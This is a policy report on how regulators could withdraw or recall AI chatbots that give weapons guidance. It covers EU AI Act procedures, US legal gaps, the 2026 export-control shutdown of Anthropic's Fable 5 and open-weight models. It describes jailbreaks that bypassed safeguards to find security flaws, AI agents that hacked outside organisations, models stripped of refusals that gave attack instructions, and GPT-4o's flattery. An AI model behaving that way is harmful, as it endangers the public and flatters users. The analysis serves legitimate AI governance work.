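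The calculation so far compares withdrawal with doing nothing, but a provider can usually block the dangerous subject instead. Suppose a filter prevents 4,500 of the 5,000 deaths (90 percent) and sacrifices 75 of the 1,500 lives (5 percent). Withdrawing the whole product would then prevent only another 500 deaths and sacrifice another 1,425 lives, so the filter is clearly better. If the filter prevented only half of the deaths, withdrawal would prevent another 2,500 and sacrifice the same 1,425 lives, so withdrawal would be better. With these figures, withdrawal becomes the better choice once the filter prevents less than about 70 percent of the deaths.

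## Who has the legal power to order a withdrawal?

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has the clearest power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a provider that does not comply. There is no public sign that it has made such a request. In the United States, no federal agency has a general power to recall an AI model. Officials have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export controls. The main state laws on advanced AI require companies to disclose risks rather than get approval.

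### Which models the EU rules cover

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office. A national regulator worried about a model can ask the Commission to act.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The term roughly means that a model is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health or safety. The harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable, so the Commission does not have to wait for an attack.

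Regulators currently identify these models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the cut-off at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That is 100 times the level at which a model counts as general-purpose. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above the cut-off, so the leading chatbots of 2026 almost certainly are too.

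The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of biological danger, because a small model trained on the right scientific papers could give better information about pathogens than a much larger one. The Commission can classify a model below the cut-off as a systemic risk on other grounds. But most specialised biological tools are not general-purpose models, so these rules do not apply to them.

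### From a warning to a fine

If testers find that a leading chatbot accurately answers plain questions about making a contagious pathogen, they could tell the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must give the facts and reasons, and Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that at least a simple majority of the panel must support it. The Commission can act without an alert and does not have to act on one.

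The Commission would probably begin by asking for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* entitles it to the documents that providers must keep on their models, and to anything else it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. For this chatbot, it might ask for the company's uplift studies, its classifiers' error rates and its records of earlier harmful answers. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

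If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights. It can also make the provider turn off any logging that would reveal what the examiners are testing.

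This level of access should let examiners test a model both with and without its safeguards. Finding independent examiners may be harder, because few organisations can test for biological risk and some of the best already work with the providers. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

Before each of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a dialogue about remedies, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Most cases of weapons guidance would probably end this way,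 because a provider can usually offer to block the dangerous subject and let the AI Office retest the product.

If the dialogue fails, the European Commission can request measures under Article 93. It can request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The only condition for requesting that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled is that this be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article makes it easier to request a withdrawal than a better filter, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. Under EU law's general principle of proportionality, the Commission would in practice have to explain why a milder measure would not work.

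The Act sets no minimum level of uplift or number of failed tests. In practice, the Commission would probably need evidence of both uplift and failed safeguards, not just one alarming transcript.

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores an Article 93 request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading information or denies examiners access.

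Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The weakness of this procedure is that it ends in a fine rather than a shutdown. A fine of three percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. A company that earns much more than that in Europe might find it cheaper to pay once than to leave the market. But the Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, and few large companies would want to be known for defying a request about biological weapons.

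### An emergency order

The July 2026 rules also let the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before a full investigation.

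This is probably the most useful power for a serious case of weapons guidance, because the ordinary steps could take months. But it requires a breach of the Act, so it would be hard to use against a provider that had complied fully but whose model still turned out to be dangerous. A provider could also challenge the power itself. The Commission adopted these rules under provisions that authorise it to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a court might decide that a power to ban a product has to be in the Act.

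### Chatbots as systems

The Commission can also act against an AI system, such as the ChatGPT application, rather than the model inside it. Amendments in 2026 made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. These systems include the main chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before withdrawing or recalling a system, the AI Office must notify the national authority for each affected market. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office also gained the power to inspect premises and impose penalties that accumulate until a company complies.

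Accumulating penalties would put more pressure on a company than a single fine. But the Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and giving weapons guidance is not on its list of high-risk uses. The procedure was also still a draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The rules on models are therefore the more promising route for weapons guidance.

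### Weapons in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the method fairly open. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta declined.

CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When the code came out, the Commission gave "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of systemic risk in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Signatories must run state-of-the-art tests, which can include uplift studies, and compare the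 results with measurable risk levels they set in advance. They should release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

The duty continues after release. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists commitments to monitor models on the market and decide whether to keep making them available. The code's detailed measures include withdrawal and recall among the steps a signatory should take, as necessary, when a risk is no longer acceptable. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, which weakens the commitment. But the AI Office receives the company's framework and its report on each model, so it can challenge a company that ignores its own limits.

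The code also reflects both sides of the argument about withdrawal. It endorses precaution when scientific data are incomplete, but it also encourages methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Samwald and colleagues add that a risk assessment should consider the system around a model. This suggests that a good filter can count as a remedy even if the model itself is unchanged. The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall don't settle that question.

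Signing the code does not protect a company from an Article 93 request. CSET describes a presumption that signatories comply with the Act, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta, which has not signed, still has to obey the Act and can expect more requests for information.

### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission calls informal talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which an employee could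 use to report that a chatbot's safeguards are failing.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Most had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission did not reveal whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about OpenAI agents that had misused other organisations' computer systems, not about weapons guidance. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

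By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Those cases raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) examines a related question, whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally. A chatbot on sale in Europe that gives weapons guidance would raise neither question, because it is clearly on the market.

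No Article 93 request is public, but the Commission may have threatened one, since its talks with companies are confidential. It may also lack the staff for many cases. The unit responsible for the new powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026), roughly one for each provider that received a request in August. According to Christoph, the organisation Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

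A full case might take about two years, judging by the Commission's record with social media. Its main rules for very large platforms took effect in August 2023, and it opened a case against X within months, but it issued no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. A chatbot version may be on sale for only a few months, so a two-year case would probably end after the company had replaced that version.

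### Why no US agency can recall a chatbot

American law divides recall powers among agencies by type of product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls of cars, including for faulty driving software. The Food and Drug Administration can order recalls of medical devices, some of which are computer programs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household goods, but its law defines a consumer product as an "article", a word that describes physical goods much better than online services. An AI model in a car or medical device can therefore be subject to a recall, but a general-purpose chatbot fits none of these categories.

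Export controls are the closest thing the government has used to a power to order a withdrawal. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or to share it with foreign nationals inside the United States. The government used export law against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Officials can act quickly under this power because they do not have to persuade a court that the product is defective. A company that cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones may have to shut out both.

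But export law is meant to control what foreigners can obtain, and an American with violent aims is just as dangerous to the public. The controls also generally exempt published information, which makes them a poor tool against open-weight models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted models with published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

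The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Weapons guidance does not fit this test well, because most victims would not be users of the chatbot and its benefits to legitimate users are large. Deception would be easier to prove if a company advertised that its chatbot reliably refused weapons questions when its own tests showed otherwise.

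The FTC has obtained remedies that resemble withdrawal. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years. Both were settlements over products much narrower than a general-purpose chatbot. If a company refused to settle, the FTC would have to win its case to impose such a remedy.

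Product liability suits usually end in compensation, but a public nuisance claim like Florida's could lead a court to order a product off sale in that state. A content-based order would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### State laws and federal bills

California and New York have passed the best-known state laws on advanced AI, but neither law lets the state order a recall. Two federal bills would let the government keep a product off the market.

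| Law or bill | Status | What it requires or allows | Power over a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | None; fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
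| Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill from 2025 | The Department of Energy tests advanced systems | A company that does not take part cannot deploy its system |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025 | People and governments can sue AI developers over defective products | A court could order a company to stop a violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill from 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security responds to listed incidents | Emergency shutdown |

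California's SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, which writes a version of the marginal-risk argument into law.

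The incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report mostly involve actual harm, stolen weights or a loss of control. Companies would not normally have to report a tester's transcript of a dangerous answer. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general could sue a company that knew about such answers and publicly denied the danger.

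Both states considered stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its original RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it, including the ban, with rules closer to California's.

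The Hawley-Blumenthal bill fits weapons guidance best of the federal bills, and it would fine a company at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a faster response but would rarely apply to a chatbot's answers. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

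It is also uncertain whether federal law will pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a single national framework. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the future of SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends on Congress and the courts. If they were replaced, the public would lose some information about dangerous models, but no recall power would be lost because the states have not created one.

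### The United Kingdom and China

The British government set up its AI Security Institute without statutory powers. The institute can find a jailbreak and report it to the developer, as it has done repeatedly, but it cannot order the developer to withdraw the model. It relies on companies' cooperation for access to models before release, which gives it a reason to avoid confronting them.

China's government has a more direct power over chatbots. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company that discovers its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If the company refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Companies must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms for many public chatbots. These rules cover services for the public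 in mainland China, so a suspension there would not affect copies of a Chinese model in other countries.

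## What does taking a hosted model down involve?

A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours. It takes longer to find every product that depends on the model, move customers to a substitute that doesn't have the same fault, and decide when the model may return. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for about two and a half weeks. This is the only known case of a government order taking a leading model off the market everywhere. The stated concern was hacking, but withdrawing a chatbot over weapons guidance would involve most of the same steps.

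### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched both products on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and that officials did not object. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model a few days earlier.

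On Thursday evening Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and resells its models, called officials about a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find security flaws in software. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by the company. Customers lost access by about 10 p.m.

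The order did not cover Americans, but the only quick way to exclude every foreigner was to cut off all users because, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A single business account may serve hundreds of employees as well as automated programs, so knowing who pays for an account does not show who is using the model.

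### Were biological and chemical weapons part of the reason?

The order was probably not about biology or chemistry. Fable 5 had safeguards for both, and *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) lists them alongside the cybersecurity restrictions Anthropic announced at launch, which may be how the subjects became confused. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Disables Advanced Models Over U.S. Export Controls* presents the order as a sign of "intensifying biosecurity scrutiny" and the biology and chemistry filters as part of Anthropic's response. But the filters had been in place since launch, and the article gives the wrong date for the order.

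The better evidence suggests that the government was mainly worried about hacking. *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) mentions the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but says the reported bypass concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic also trained a new classifier during the shutdown to target that bypass. In August, weeks after the controls ended, it loosened its biology filters, which it would hardly have done if biology had been the government's main worry. Lutnick's letter gave no technical details, so he may have had a second, unstated concern, but there is no public evidence of one.

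The June shutdown therefore shows how a removal works in practice. It is not a precedent for withdrawing a chatbot because of weapons guidance.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that he did not specify which military uses. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) mentions an unconfirmed report that a China-linked group had already used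 the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the report with it.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's attitude and a source close to Anthropic who said the company received no details and never refused to fix anything. There is no public record of the calls. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down before issuing the order, and the company did not.

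In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other models on sale could also find. The company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all could reproduce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

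If these findings are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk, because anyone could have done the same with a weaker model. But officials were also worried about the Mythos model inside Fable 5. They thought it was more dangerous than any competitor, and that an attacker who could reach a little of its hacking ability might later reach all of it. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had already done so. Anthropic denies this. It adds that specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

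Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the jailbreak down, but its account is more convincing than the government's because Anthropic named the models it tested, while the government has published no evidence. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The June finding would therefore not have met a standard that requires both dangerous abilities and a serious failure of safeguards. The company warned that recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

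### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could switch to another. But the company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some had already built it into their work. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Helen Toner, who directs the research centre CSET, told The Irish Times that the order kept the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to use it for cyber defence.

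One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. The American company, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform". Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the company believed each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. That claim may be exaggerated, because customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. A company that had relied on a model for a year would have a much stronger complaint.

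Customers may also respond in ways that make future withdrawals harder. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that businesses might avoid the newest products or use open models they can own. If many businesses chose open models, sudden shutdowns would push them towards models that no regulator can switch off.

### How the models came back

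Access returned first to users the government trusted. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, including their foreign employees, and extended the same permission to Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

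Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government was worried about who could use the model and could check the organisations on a short list. After a withdrawal over weapons guidance, a regulator could likewise let verified vaccine laboratories regain access before the public.

Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

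### An order without a set procedure

President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models ten days before the shutdown. The order set up voluntary cooperation and gave the government no way to stop a release. Officials therefore relied on export controls, but the legal basis for doing so was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

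Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the decision rested on, whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. A company facing withdrawal would need the same information, and little of it seems to have been public, since members of Congress had to ask.

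S&P Global (2026) reports that at a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said the rules did not require one. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

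The lack of a procedure also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration said the shutdown was unrelated to that dispute. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly connected the two, and the order did not cover OpenAI's models, which The Irish Times described as comparably capable. If the department had published its criteria and applied them to every developer, outsiders could have judged whether it was treating Anthropic fairly.

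Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe products, as long as a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could still allow fast action. If a chatbot were giving the public accurate instructions for spreading a pandemic virus, a regulator should be able to suspend it at once, without holding hearings first. The regulator could then give the company its evidence within a day or two, and an independent body could confirm or cancel the suspension within a couple of weeks.

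### The practical steps

An order has to identify every version of the model and every route to it. Anthropic sold one model under two names, so an order that named only Fable 5 would have left the same model running as Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises businesses to check for aliases (alternative names that software uses to call a model) and for tools that adopt the newest model automatically. Some customers may be using a suspended model without knowing it, because a supplier has built it into a sales or programming tool.

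If a model is ordered withdrawn for giving weapons guidance, whoever issues the order would also have to consider the developer's other models. If testers find that one version answers questions about nerve agents, they should ask older and smaller versions the same questions before deciding which ones to remove.

The provider then has to cut access. It can reject every request for the model on its own service, but customers also reach models through cloud platforms and smaller resellers. The scientists in the chikungunya case, for example, used Claude through another company's platform. Greenberg Traurig warns that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stops it. A regulator should therefore ask each reseller to confirm the shutdown and then try to reach the model through that reseller's service.

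The developer's own staff should normally keep access, because they need to run the model to repair it. The June order made this harder by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from access until 26 June.

Customers need a substitute and, if possible, some notice. Greenberg Traurig says that before switching, a company should check whether its internal policies, promises to customers, data-handling rules or industry regulations require it to review the new model. A hospital that has tested one model on its patient letters can't assume that another will make the same mistakes, and ninety minutes is far too short to review the new one. If a model gives weapons guidance, its provider could often block all biology and chemistry requests within hours and give other users a week or two to move. But this would be safe only if testing showed that the block worked.

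The substitute also needs testing for the fault that led to the withdrawal. If customers move to a competitor's chatbot that answers the same dangerous questions more readily, the withdrawal could increase the risk.

A suspension order should require the provider to preserve the relevant conversations, because investigators could otherwise lose evidence. Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Without an instruction to keep them longer, records from the launch on 9 June could have been deleted from 9 July. The provider should also keep the exact version of the model and its classifiers, rather than deleting the weights immediately, because nobody can repeat the test that led to the order without them. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to record when they stopped using the model and what replaced it, which would help show whether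 anyone still had access after the deadline.

Finally, the regulator has to say what would allow the model to return. The condition has to be achievable, so it can't require that no jailbreak ever works again. But blocking a known technique in 99 percent of cases may not be enough for weapons guidance. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries the technique 69 times has about an even chance of getting through at least once (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). For Fable 5, Anthropic said the few answers that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A regulator would want specialists to confirm this for answers about a pathogen, and to know whether account monitoring stops people who keep trying.

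After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale is for hacking, but the same criteria suit weapons guidance. A regulator could set a score above which it suspends a product and a lower one at which the product may return.

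### What a rollback leaves in place

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 was much less disruptive. The company released the update to ChatGPT on 25 April, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about a day, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

A rollback leaves the product, its users and the older model in place. It would suit a case where an update had weakened a chatbot's refusals. OpenAI learned of the flattery quickly because ordinary users found it irritating and posted examples. But people who deliberately obtain weapons guidance have no reason to complain, so a company can't rely on users to tell it when a rollback is necessary.

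### What a national block leaves in place

When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy for about four weeks. The service kept running elsewhere, and people in Italy could still reach it by disguising their location.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose, which suggests that many people regained access.

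This was a minor obstacle for programmers, and would be for someone planning an attack. A national block can still pressure a company, as it did OpenAI. But it gives a country little protection against a contagious pathogen, because an attacker could use the chatbot abroad and the disease could cross the border.

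## Can a model with downloadable weights be withdrawn?

A developer can stop offering an open-weight model, but nobody can take back the copies that people have already downloaded. Under the AI Act, the first is a withdrawal and the second would be a recall. A regulator can make the model harder to find and run, which would stop some people, but the last reliable chance to keep it from a determined attacker is before the developer publishes the weights.

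### Why recall fails

Anyone who downloads a model can upload it again. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, a user called SinterForge has posted a duplicate of *Kimi K2.5*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The duplicate would remain even if Moonshot's own page were deleted. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week, and they spread through file-sharing networks despite Meta's requests to take them down. Users also publish compressed and retrained versions under new names, and anyone enforcing a recall would have to find those too.

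Someone with a private copy of the model can run it without the provider's classifiers, and a skilled user can also remove its trained refusals.

In April 2026, a Department of Homeland Security research centre held a closed-door session where members of the House of Representatives questioned American and foreign AI models whose refusals no longer worked. The models answered questions about bombs and kidnapping, according to a Politico report reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). In the centre's own research, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while an altered one gave step-by-step instructions. Representative Andy Ogles said that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

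The session showed that people can easily get models without working refusals, but not that the models' answers were accurate or better than a web search. The members who spoke to Politico mostly described bombings and shootings, not pathogens or nerve agents.

Developers also can't monitor copies of their models on private computers, because they receive no records from them. OpenAI found the people asking about poisons, and Anthropic found its five research cases, because the conversations took place on their own services. The lack of known weapons cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

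### What a regulator can still do

A regulator can ask hosting sites to delist the model. This would stop casual users, and it would work best in the first hours, before many people have copies. It requires every large site to cooperate, including foreign ones.

Barring companies from hosting the model commercially would probably achieve more, because the largest open models don't fit on ordinary computers. The chip company NVIDIA offers one of them to customers, and its *Kimi-K3* page gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a high-end gaming graphics card. Most people therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can comply with an order to stop offering it. A milder order could let the company keep offering the model if it added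 classifiers and monitored accounts.

Even under a hosting ban, an attacker with enough money could rent bare servers and run a copy. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less. A ban might therefore keep a given level of ability away from most individuals for about a year.

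Fining the developer doesn't affect existing copies, but it gives that developer and others a reason to test their next models more carefully. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. A fine is a serious threat to a company like Amazon, which has large sales in Europe, but less of a threat to a foreign start-up with few customers or assets there.

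A regulator can also try to stop later versions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so an order against new releases could have kept the improvements from the public. Others could still train K3 further themselves, though few could afford to do as much.

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For about a week and a half, a regulator could have withdrawn it like any other hosted model. A more useful rule could require developers to leave such an interval before releasing the weights of any powerful open model, and make it long enough for independent testing.

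### How close open models are to hosted ones

Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best hosted models in general ability by an average of four months, as measured by its combined index of tests. The difference in score is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October K3.1 Pro even passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another combined index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

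These averages hide large differences between subjects. Lambert (2026) makes this point about all such figures in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. The scores Amazon (2026) published when it released its open-weight model Ergo in December show how large the differences can be. The first four models in the table are open-weight and the last two are hosted. Scores are percentages, except for the index scores in the second row.

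| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Beam | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 42.0 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Multi-step work (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Amazon's unpublished tasks (FMR-Bench) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 26.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Science (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

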